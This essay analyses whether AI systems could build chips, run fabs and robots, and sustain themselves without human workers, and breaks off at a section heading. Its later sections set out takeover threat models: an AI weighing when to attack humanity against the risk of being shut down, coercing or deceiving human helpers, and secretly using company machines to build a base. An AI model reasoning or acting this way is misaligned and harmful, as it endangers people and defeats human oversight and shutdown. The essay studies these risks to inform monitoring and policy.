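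Better tools haven't yet made chips more likely to work the first time. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* reports an industry survey in which only 5% of respondents said their chip didn't need another round of manufacturing, down from 14.4% in 2024. The scientist who leads the survey warned against blaming any single cause, and chips may be getting harder to design. By late 2026, agents could turn a description of a small chip into a layout with little help, but on large commercial chips people still decided what to build and when it was ready.

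### Learning what nobody wrote down

Manufacturing a finished design takes knowledge, much of it tacit. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed about how serious an obstacle this is. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

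Cotra gave two answers. One was that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work of those people in Taiwan would be profitable. The other was that AI may become so good at learning in general that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through trial and error.

Her first answer depends on people helping before they disappear. AI companies would need records of what technicians do and how the machines respond, and TSMC has good reasons to guard them. Lee also wasn't sure that automation would pay so well, since a fab might not run much faster without its workers. The interviewer, Clara Collier, replied that plans to build fabs in America keep running into a shortage of trained people, and Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee then suggested that the real bottleneck might be moving Taiwanese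 know-how to America. If he is right, the know-how is harder to get but also more valuable to automate. Collier also said that companies may have little reason to train AI to make some obscure component further up the supply chain, even though the fabs would stop without it.

The second answer requires experiments, though it doesn't require anyone's help. If every lesson took a full six-month pass through the fab, ten lessons in a row would take five years. A clever system could learn much faster by trying different settings on different wafers and measuring the results after each step. It would still need equipment that worked well enough to experiment on, and some mistakes could damage that equipment.

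Lee's example doesn't refute the chip argument, because a superintelligence under the humanity-level definition is already better than the Taiwanese engineers at running their fabs. It either has their know-how or can manage without it. But the example does count against assuming that a system better than everyone at mathematics and programming would also be better at running fabs. The people left behind in Lee's story would include nearly all of the world's best scientists, and he still expects them to struggle.

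Alexandr Wang of Meta came close to accepting this in November 2026, though he drew a more optimistic conclusion about AI's abilities. In a post soon after Levent Alpöge's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Wang argued that a lack of intelligence was no longer what kept AI from greatly surpassing humanity in every field. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He pointed out that AI had also been short of know-how and context in programming and cybersecurity, but had made rapid progress in both over the previous two years.

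That record is encouraging for chip design, where an agent can get quick results from simulations, but it is weaker evidence about fabs, where tests are slow and companies keep the most useful data secret. Much of the difficulty in chipmaking comes from know-how and experimentation, so even if Wang is right about intelligence, the system Wang describes might not be able to make chips.

### Planning without prices

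Even a system that had mastered every step would still have to coordinate them, and Hayek doubted that any central planner could gather enough local facts to do this without prices. Economists disagree about whether AI changes this. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023), argue that more computing power can't replace markets, because the knowledge in prices doesn't exist until people buy and sell things they own. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), argue that AI could make central control more efficient, because it can turn local know-how into data and process far more of it in one place.

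Boettke and Candela's argument is most persuasive when a planner has to serve millions of people who want different things. A system that made chips for its own use would already know what it wanted. It would still have to decide how to use scarce materials, but it could do this without a market. Suppose an extra kilogram of tin would allow 50 more chips if used in light sources for lithography and 30 more if used in solder. The system should move tin from solder to light sources until an extra kilogram would add the same number of chips in either use. It could then use that number in place of a market price when deciding how to use tin.

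To calculate it, the system would need accurate and recent facts from every site. If a million machines each sent a 1,000-character report every minute, the total would be about one gigabyte a minute, which ordinary computers can handle. People share information much more slowly. Shrikar Nag, whose company Tymeline is developing agents to coordinate chip projects, told WFTV that even well-run projects often rely on information that is one or two weeks old, because that is how often teams hold reviews. Nag has a product to sell, but agents that read test results and suppliers' messages as they arrived could clearly shorten the delay.

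Facts that no sensor records are harder to collect, and whoever notices them has to pass them on. Managers in planned economies often hid spare capacity so that planners wouldn't raise their targets. Copies of an AI system that shared a goal would have no such motive. But the agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had no reason to hide anything either, and some still ignored failures they had seen.

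Even if Hayek is right that prices work better than a central plan, a single system might be able to use prices too. While people still ran the mines and factories, it could buy from them and use market prices to guide its decisions. If it later had to manage without people, its copies could trade with one another. Genewein and colleagues describe AI collectives that coordinate through auctions and prices as well as ones that plan centrally, and they expect different forms of organisation to suit different situations.

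## Whether it could do the physical work without people

A system that had planned every step of making a chip would still need people or machines to carry the wafers, replace worn-out pumps and mine quartz. How much of this work it would have to do itself depends on what "alone" means. It could mean directing people who do the physical work, operating existing fabs with robots while people supply materials and spare parts, or reproducing the whole chain, from the mine to the data centre, without people.

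Cotra described an extreme form of directing people in her debate with Lee. Workers would wear earpieces and head-mounted cameras, and the AI would tell them what to do, so they wouldn't need to be trained chipmakers. Cotra and Lee agree that this would become possible before AI was fully self-sufficient. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Directing people mostly requires the thinking and coordinating that agents are already learning to do. The workers would still need some skill, since they could drop a mirror even if they knew exactly how to replace it.

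### Running the fabs that exist

Fabs already automate much of their routine work. In a typical modern fab, vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software routes each box. Robot arms inside the machines handle the wafers, partly because people shed skin and hair that would ruin the chips. This automation is how TSMC can use so little labour per wafer.

Lee guessed that most of the remaining work is fixing machines when they break, which is why somebody has to be there at night. Samsung has reportedly aimed to run fabs without people by 2030. Even if it succeeds, people elsewhere will still make the gases, photoresist and spare parts, and suppliers' engineers may still have to visit when a machine fails in an unfamiliar way. A fab with nobody on the production floor would meet the operating standard for "alone" but be far from reproducing itself.

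Cotra wants someone to survey which jobs people and robots do at each stage of AI's supply chain, starting with how automated TSMC is, and then track how the human share shrinks. Without such a survey, it's hard to tell how close the industry is to either standard.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone called a self-sufficient AI population, which corresponds to reproducing the whole chain. It is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She wanted a clearer target for forecasts than AGI, which some people think has already arrived.

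Just to stay switched on, the systems would have to maintain power stations, cooling equipment and buildings. To grow, they would have to run the whole supply chain for chips, starting with the quartz mines, and build new data centres and power stations. They could put this off by making their software more efficient, which would fit more copies on the same chips, but Cotra expects those improvements to run out eventually. Over longer periods they might have to find new raw materials, cope with pollution from their factories and protect the power grid from solar storms.

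The systems might not need to make many chips at first. Suppose they run on a million processors and a tenth of the working ones fail each year. If they can't make any more, about 350,000 will be left after ten years. If they can make 100,000 a year, the number will hold steady. If they can make only 50,000 a year, it will fall and level off near 500,000. A slow, wasteful fab could therefore keep a smaller number of processors running, but it would have to keep working for as long as the AI did.

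Self-sufficiency is the strictest sense of "alone", but a self-sufficient AI wouldn't have to beat humanity at everything. It might make worse chips than TSMC does now. Self-sufficiency also depends on where people have put AI to work. An AI capable of running the power grid might have no robots at the power stations when everyone died, and the electricity could fail before it built any. Cotra doubts that deployment within the AI industry would lag more than a couple of years behind what AI can do, because AI companies, fabs and equipment makers would race to automate their own work.

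### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median forecast is fifty years. He puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Lee bases his forecast on years of reporting on robots. In about 2020 he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere, even though he didn't think they had needed a major hardware breakthrough. He suspects that the need for repairs and human help, along with thin profits, held them back. Cotra expects a different pattern because companies are automating physical and intellectual work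 at the same time, and because she expects AI to become much more intelligent.

An older forecast was more pessimistic than either about the next two decades. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work by 2043, at or below the cost of human labor. They gave a 60% chance to cheap, capable robots and 46% to enough chips and power, each assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplying these gives a 28% chance of having the robots, chips and power, even if the software is ready and cheap to run.

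Much of their doubt about chips came from not knowing how many of them AI would need. They thought 100,000 wafers' worth would be easy to make and a billion wafers' worth nearly impossible. At its current capacity of about 17 million wafers a year, TSMC would need about two days to make the smaller amount and nearly 60 years to make the larger. More efficient AI software would therefore make self-sufficiency easier, even without better robots.

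### Hands, and what controls them

Lee's main doubt about today's humanoid robots is their hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because it takes exactly the right force. Human hands are full of touch sensors that help with this.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, that companies were wrong to train robots on videos of people using their hands, because the videos contain no information about touch or force. He added that nobody had made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, so most robots still used two parallel fingers or suction cups. A colleague he quoted guessed that the new robots were accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.

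Robot hands have improved since then. The best now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that a spin-off of the robot maker AgiBot has launched a hand with touch sensors over its whole surface, and has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands of various kinds. The sensors weaken the objection that robots can't feel what they are holding, but that doesn't show that the fingers will last in a factory.

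Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, agrees in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that people began handling radioactive material with remote-controlled arms in the late 1940s and have since used similar machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees have farmed and welded with a prosthesis that is little more than a split hook. If a person can do a job through a machine, the machine's body is good enough for that job, and only the control is missing.

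At a training centre in southern China, people guide humanoid robots through physical tasks, with poor results. *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes trainers using headsets and handheld controllers to guide robots through sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. A novice might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced trainer one in 50. Since humans were guiding the robots, a lack of intelligence can't explain all the failures. The controllers may explain some of these failures, since they may not let trainers feel what the robots are touching. Training data may also require cleaner movements than the job itself does. Industry executives nevertheless told Reuters that the hardware was excellent and that the robots lacked the intelligence for general work.

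General-purpose AI is starting to help with controlling robots. OpenAI's Astra is a language model that wasn't designed to control machines, but Hindustan Times reports that it can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm and a video feed. Robots might also learn from one another's experience, though little of it has been recorded so far. According to TV Azteca's *Hacen Kung-fu pero fallan en las fábricas* (2026), the industry has about 500,000 hours of training data and estimates that it needs 100 million. A fleet of 100,000 robots that each recorded 20 hours a week would supply that much in about a year. If the estimate is roughly right, the data shortage may not last long once enough robots are at work.

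### Wear and repair

A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Lee compared this with a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out. Nobody would find that robot worth buying, however good its hands were.

By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. If it breaks beyond repair after one week, it will have saved only about $5,000. TV Azteca reports that humanoids now work at about 20% of human speed, and at that rate the same robot would take 30 weeks to pay for itself.

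An AI that had to survive without people would care less about profit than about how much work its robots had left after repairing one another. If each robot works for *T* hours between breakdowns and a repair takes *R* hours of another robot's time, the share of the fleet's work that goes on repairs is

$$\frac{R}{T}$$

If each robot breaks down once a week (168 hours) and another robot needs eight hours to repair it, about 5% of the fleet's working time goes to repairs. If each robot breaks down every 20 hours, the share is 40%. If repairs take longer than the time between breakdowns, the fleet can't keep up and will eventually stop. A weekly breakdown that would ruin a business might be tolerable for a self-sufficient AI, as long as robots could do the repairs and make the spare parts, which are among the hardest jobs to automate.

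Hindustan Times notes that building a robot to do a task once is much easier than building one to do it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a dusty factory or outdoors. Mines are dirty and unpredictable, while a fab is about the cleanest and most predictable place a robot could work. This is one reason to expect robots to run existing fabs well before they can reproduce the whole supply chain. An industry representative says in cash.ch's *Tech-Unternehmer* (2026) that in today's factories, ordinary robot arms are usually more reliable than humanoids and stay in service for more hours.

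### The last one per cent

Those ordinary arms are also central to Lee's argument that people will remain necessary. For most tasks, a company can buy a cheap, durable machine that does 90% of the work and hire someone to carry the parts to it. Automation then spreads without robots that can do the rest. The remaining tasks are also scattered around the world. If the supply chain needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do what the machines can't.

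He also doubts that anyone can predict how long the remaining tasks will take to automate. Ten years ago, the software in Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%, which turned out to be very hard. Cotra thinks the remaining tasks may be automated at around the same time once robots become general enough. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because their training covered all of these. She expects something similar for physical work.

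Binder also replies that if people still had to do one task in every 20, they could leave the other 19 to machines and concentrate on that one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer to the claim that a few tasks machines can't do would prevent rapid growth, if people can learn those tasks and move to where the work is. But it doesn't show that machines could manage without people, because the twentieth task would still require them.

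A chip factory with 1,000 machines, each of which breaks down every 50 days on average, would have about 20 breakdowns a day. If robots could fix 19 of these and the other needed a person, the factory would run normally with a few technicians on call. Without them, it would lose a machine a day, and after 100 days nearly a tenth of its machines would be idle. It could stop long before that if the broken machines included every one that can do some essential step. So a system that can do 95% of the repairs could still be unable to keep the factory open without people.

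### Humanoid robots at the end of 2026

Lee sees humanoids as an early warning of full automation. If companies mostly build specialised robots, he expects people to keep the awkward jobs, but if humanoids start to replace whole workers, he would believe that automation could reach 100% after a decade or so. Specialised robots still far outnumber humanoids, which are a tiny fraction of the five million factory robots reported in Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

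The number of humanoid robots is growing fast, though nobody has an exact count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two estimates of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026, 19,100 and just over 22,000, while a Chinese industry group claims that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. The research firm Counterpoint, which made the 22,000 estimate, put the total for the first nine months at over 38,000, according to Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026). The industry shipped about 20,000 in all of 2025.

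Most of these robots don't make anything. In the first half of the year, entertainment and performances accounted for 33.6% of shipments, data collection and research for 27%, and manufacturing for only 12.8%, or about 2,800 robots. Reuters found that government purchases and subsidies were propping up demand. The boss of one Chinese robotics company called much of what people see "dancing disguised as working". Some robots do have real jobs, such as those Xataka describes in pharmacies, which find medicines and prepare orders while pharmacists check the prescriptions.

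Cotra asked Lee whether people should extrapolate the trend if good robots existed and production doubled every year. If companies shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled shipments each year, the cumulative total would pass 100 million in 2036, just after the ten years in which Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, so annual doubling would fit the fast end of his range. Reuters quotes a bank's forecast of 1.2 million shipments a year by 2030, which would require slightly faster growth than doubling. Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of the trend, but also about how many the AI would need.

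Prices tend to fall as production grows. On a learning curve, each doubling of the total number ever made cuts the cost by roughly the same percentage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research institute Forethought, notes that solar panels became more than 200 times cheaper while installed capacity rose more than 100,000-fold. Their price therefore fell by about 27% per doubling. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about $23,000, according to Hindustan Times. If they followed the solar curve for another eleven doublings, they would cost about $700, which is hard to believe for a machine with so many motors and batteries. Lee accepts that learning curves make costs fairly predictable once production takes off. However, a lower price doesn't by itself make parts such as the elbow more durable.

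### What fast thinking can't speed up

Even with excellent robots, physical work takes time. Suppose a project takes three years, two of thinking and one of physical work, with no overlap between them. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people do, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{3}{\frac{2}{s}+1}$$

Thinking ten times as fast makes the project 2.5 times as fast, and thinking 100 times as fast makes it 2.94 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 3 times as fast, because the year of physical work remains.

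Faster thinking could speed up building a fab even less. If a fab takes a year to design, two years to build and equip, and six months to produce its first chips, infinitely fast thinking would cut the total from three and a half years to two and a half, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. In an existing fab, most decisions have been made before a wafer enters. Processing the wafer takes up to six months, and a faster thinker would barely shorten that time unless it also changed how the fab worked.

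But it could shorten the physical time by changing how the fab worked. Wafers spend part of those months waiting for busy machines. If waiting took up half the time, better scheduling and spare machines might save most of three months. Construction times vary too. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, although large factories usually take one to two years. A fab is harder to build than a car factory, but a system that coordinated robot crews around the clock might still save a lot of time.

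Better plans can also reduce the number of trials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that experiments and equipment would hold back a huge AI research workforce. It argues that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best ones and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Suppose the physical work in the three-year project consists of four three-month trials. If better planning makes three of them unnecessary, infinitely fast thinking finishes the project in three months, and the speed-up rises from 3 to 12.

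How many trials a chipmaker could skip depends on what it doesn't yet know. If existing data don't settle how a new photoresist behaves, the chipmaker has to measure it, and much of what technicians know is tacit. Forethought concludes that a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely, partly because rapid progress in mathematics and computing can make up for slow progress in other fields. That makes sense for an average across all technology, but a chip needs every step to work, so fast progress on its design can't make up for a deposition process that still doesn't work.

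### Robots that build more robots

The other way to save time is to do more physical work at once, and robots could make this possible by building more robots. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that if the factories that now make about 90 million cars a year were converted, they might make between 100 million and one billion human-sized robots a year. Those robots could then build more factories, power stations and chip plants.

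Binder estimated how quickly the economy could grow if AI and robots replaced all the workers and the economy put everything it made into further growth. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment each one used. In his calculation, output doubled about once a year. It still doubled in well under two years after he allowed for the time it takes to build things.

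The current economy grows far more slowly because it can't manufacture workers. Doubling the number of factories is of little use if nobody is available to staff the new ones, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder calculates that a robot economy that gave half its output to people would double every 20 months. Over ten years, it would become 64 times as large, compared with about 1,000 times if it doubled every year.

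Growth would begin more slowly, since almost none of the necessary robots exist yet. Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Forethought's estimate of how fast a fully automated economy could double is similar. In a model from the research group Epoch AI, output grows by 30% a year once general-purpose robots cost less than $10,000, doubling about every two and a half years. 80,000 Hours cites Forethought's calculation that 5% of the available solar energy could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, so energy wouldn't limit growth for a long time.

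These estimates describe what would happen after someone had solved the problems that worry Lee. Binder assumes an AI that can do any remote job at a competitive cost and argues that it could therefore operate robots well. He says current systems are not close to that. He also found that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth, but leading-edge chips could still take years to make even if they were affordable. In the tables, doubling an industry only requires doubling its inputs, so they can't show how long Zeiss would need to double its production of mirrors for EUV machines. Older kinds of chip might have to substitute for leading-edge ones in the meantime.

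Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 economic indicators, reported no decisive evidence of a transformation as of July 2026. This is only weak evidence against Binder's forecast, which applies only once machines can do the work, because humanoids were still mostly used for performances and data collection.

### Machines that grow instead

Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence in a data centre could direct people and robots in biology laboratories until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. She suggests AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which reproduce within hours and are made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. 80,000 Hours cites fruit flies, which can reproduce a brain and a miniature "robot" in about a week.

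Living things show that small self-copying machines are possible. They also repair themselves, which Lee thinks robots can't do. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Lee concedes that enough clever AIs would probably find a way eventually, but he thinks developing such a different kind of technology might take decades. Cotra is less confident that it would take so long, and says she and Lee disagree about how quickly a system far more intelligent than the best humans could invent radically new technology.

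Physical work would be slow here too, because cells take time to grow and experiments on them often fail. Nobody has made an artificial organism that can run an AI, so this route is much more speculative than building better robots. If it worked, the AI could become self-sufficient without being able to make computer chips.

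## Whether needing human workers limits such a system's power

The chip example also supports a more comforting argument. As long as AI runs on chips that people make, it has a reason to keep those people alive, because without them it would eventually run out of chips. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post by AI Impacts, makes this case about transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society completely). It responds to Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict, since the AI would soon stop working too if everyone dropped dead tomorrow.

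### The dependence argument

AI Impacts' reasoning has six steps:

1. An AI needs electricity, buildings and working processors.
2. People keep all of these going, and much of what they know exists only in their heads.
3. So an AI that killed everyone would eventually stop working unless it could do their jobs.
4. It could be confident of doing those jobs only if it had practised them, and people would notice.
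5. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them.
6. So such an AI would not kill everyone before it had visibly learned to manage without them.

Good robots would not be enough to get around step 3, because they would also need skills that few people have, such as knowing how to repair a power station. The AI might instead force or persuade skilled workers to help until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible but thinks it would be hard, because the AI would need workers with the right skills in many countries and couldn't just choose a small group who were easy to persuade.

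Step 5 doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care about the future. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone, though it concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide. The argument also concerns only extinction, so it gives no reason to think that an AI would leave people in charge.

A commenter complained that the post exaggerates the AI's problems by never considering how an AI that wanted to survive would try to solve them. Step 3 in particular depends on how much time the AI would have.

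### What would run out first

Without human workers, an AI would run out of electricity long before it ran out of chips. Power grids would probably fail within days or weeks if nobody operated them, and an ordinary data centre would then shut down even if it had spare processors. An AI that had prepared could keep a small part of itself running on solar panels, which typically last 25 to 30 years. Suppose a processor and its cooling use one kilowatt continuously, and a 400-watt panel averages 60 watts over day and night. Each processor would then need about 17 panels, plus batteries. That is manageable for a hundred processors but not for a million, so the AI's chances of continuing to run without people depend heavily on how much computing power it needs to think well.

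A superintelligent system with a supply of electricity might not need new chips for decades. AI Impacts estimates that a processor lasts about five to seven years. If processors wear out through use, a system that ran a tenth of its stock at a time and stored the rest could make a six-year supply last 60 years. It could also take over all the processors that had been serving people.

A system that depends on human workers would have to build an industry to replace them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that any AI that killed everyone and then ruled the planet would need robots that could manage without people, but that these could be fairly ordinary machines. Its guess is that building them would take around one year, with chip fabs as the main difficulty. That looks very optimistic, since people take years to build a single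 fab even with suppliers all over the world.

Some people think a handful of robots could be enough to start with, because they could build more from scrapped cars and other leftovers. Others expect each generation of improvised robots to be less reliable than the last. Suppose 100 robots each build 1.5 successors before they wear out, but every later generation builds 20% fewer per robot. The next four generations will have 150, 180, 173 and 133 robots, and the numbers will keep falling. The plan works only if the robots learn to make good parts before the old parts run out.

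A chip industry for an AI's own use could be much simpler than the present one, which people designed to make huge numbers of chips cheaply. An AI that could wait decades could fill warehouses with slow electron-beam machines, which are far easier to build than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

Even so, an AI that attacked before it was self-sufficient would be taking a risk. AI Impacts treats that risk as unacceptable, but waiting is risky too, because people might shut the AI down or build a rival. If the chance of this is 5% a year and self-sufficiency is ten years away, the AI has a 40% chance of losing while it waits. It would do better to attack at once if it thought its chance of failing, including failing to rebuild afterwards, was below 40%. If the risk of waiting is only 1% a year, the threshold falls to about 10%. So the more an AI expects people to shut it down or replace it,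 the less its dependence on them deters it from attacking.

### Practising in plain sight

Step 4 has a different weakness, because noticing what an AI is doing helps only if people object to it. AI Impacts is probably right that people could more easily notice an AI running a fab or a power grid than work out whether it was deceiving them about its goals. But if companies race to automate their own work, as Cotra expects, they will fund the practice the AI needs and welcome each success.

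Robots that worked well in a chip factory would look the same whether or not the AI running them was safe. By the time anyone had a reason to remove them, the factory might not be able to operate without them. Visible progress towards AI that can operate without human workers is therefore a useful warning only if somebody decides beforehand how to respond to it.

### Ruling people and outliving them

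In her post on self-sufficient AI, Cotra says AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they wouldn't survive either. But she thinks they could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did important physical jobs.

Human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. The occupiers didn't have to know how to do everyone's job, because most people kept doing their own. An AI in a similar position could get its chips from the people who make them now.

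Dependence on people limits what rulers can do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the worst governments and economies of the past relied on people, which left those people some influence and meant that a system would eventually collapse if it failed to meet their basic needs. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose power in this way without any AI attempting a takeover.

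Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model of bargaining to work out how much protection dependence gives. The model covers an AI that cares nothing for people and shares resources with them only when this pays. Such an AI will accept a deal that leaves people better off than they were before AI only if

$$(1-\theta) + \gamma > x$$

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people's cooperation.
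- γ (gamma) is the damage people could do to the AI if there were no deal, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- x is the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose people need 10% of resources to stay as well off as before, and can't do the AI any damage. If the AI would be only 40% as productive without them, their cooperation is worth 60% of its output, so it gains by giving them 10%. Once it would be 95% as productive without them, their cooperation is worth only 5%, and it would reject any deal that gave them 10%. To get that much, they would have to be able to destroy more than another 5% of its output.

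The condition shows only that a good deal is possible. An AI that bargained well enough could give people just what they needed to keep working, even if it depended on them completely. Mohseni also shows that dependence gives workers no leverage if the AI can get the same help from someone else. ASML has leverage because nobody else makes EUV machines, but a worker who follows instructions through an earpiece has very little because almost anyone could replace them. The few companies and governments that control the chip supply would therefore get the benefits of that control, and everyone else would depend on how those few treated them.

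The model assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, which Lee doubts. Its baseline is people's situation before AI, so people could fall below it and still be far from extinct. But the model explains why making chips protects people only temporarily. Mohseni notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

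### How many people the AI needs

If AI's dependence on human workers protects people, it would be useful to know how much of that dependence is left. Mohseni recommends monitoring it alongside AI's capabilities, and Cotra and Lee discussed a way to do so. Cotra wants a survey of the AI industry that would count how many people it takes to keep the current population of AIs going, and track how that number changes. She guesses that it takes tens of millions today.

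If the number of people an AI needed fell to thousands, it could find enough helpers without winning over whole countries. It would have to recruit or coerce about one in every 270 people alive to get 30 million helpers, but only one in every eight million to get 1,000. Cotra says that once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes an important part of how AI might take over.

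Lee doubts the number of workers could fall that far while people were still needed at all. Besides miners, he mentions the people who cut down trees, climb telephone poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. These jobs are so spread out that the workers couldn't all live in one place. He isn't sure whether the total would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions. He also argues that if an AI could get by with only 1,000 human bodies, it could replace them with robots, even if the robots broke down every week. Cotra replies that she is imagining millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining odd jobs.

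Keeping one person on site at all hours takes about five people working 40-hour weeks. Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers come from more than 350 factories, so keeping one person on duty in each would take about 1,750 people. That is within Cotra's range, but it leaves out the power stations, the mines and the factories' own suppliers. If the whole network had 20,000 sites, it would need 100,000 people. Feeding them would also require some of the farmers and coffee growers that a machine could do without. Lee is probably right that thousands of workers would be too few for an industry like today's, but they might be enough for an AI that needed only a small, simple industry.

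The count also leaves out how hard each person is to replace. An AI that needed a million people for jobs anyone could learn in an hour might be less dependent on humans than one that needed 500 particular engineers at Zeiss. Cotra recognises this and asks how much expertise of their own the workers would need if the AI could direct them. It would make sense to publish two numbers, one for everyone the AI needs and one for those it couldn't replace within a year.

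### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent or making their own chips. He defines defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes each AI can do roughly what a remote worker can, and that the AIs all cooperate against people for some reason.

His argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

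$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, though only about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and make their own software more efficient, until there are billions of them.

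Karnofsky thinks people's ability to switch off the computers would make things harder for the AIs but wouldn't stop them. The AIs could recruit human allies, by deceit, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and have them rent property and servers. Officially, all of this would belong to people, so the authorities might not realise what it was for. The AIs could also pretend to do their normal work for a company while using its machines for themselves. Once they had a safe base, they could build up enough weapons and allies to make it dangerous to attack, as some small countries have.

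These AIs would depend on people for a long time. People would make the chips the AIs needed to grow in number, and would pay the rent and repair the equipment at their first bases. Karnofsky's scenario is therefore a direct reply to the view that such dependence rules out a takeover. Its weakest assumption is that hundreds of millions of copies would cooperate and keep their plans secret. Teams of identical agents already fail to coordinate on much simpler work, and a few copies could ruin the plan by revealing it while people still controlled most of the computers.

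Noah Smith sets a more demanding standard, with three requirements: lasting autonomy, capable robots and an automated AI production chain. On Noahpinion in March 2026, he bet that an AI with all three could take control of Earth immediately. If he was wrong, he thought he probably wouldn't be in three or four years. He suggested that people who don't want to hand over the planet consider restricting at least one of them.

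Smith bets that the three conditions together are enough, which doesn't mean that each is necessary. Karnofsky's AIs need lasting autonomy from the beginning, but they can use human allies instead of robots and buy chips from human factories. A ban on fully automated chip production wouldn't stop this, but it would still be worth having because it would keep some people irreplaceable and make it riskier for an AI to kill everyone. Restricting autonomy would do more to prevent a takeover, but it would also make agents much less useful.

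### Takeover, extinction and the fab

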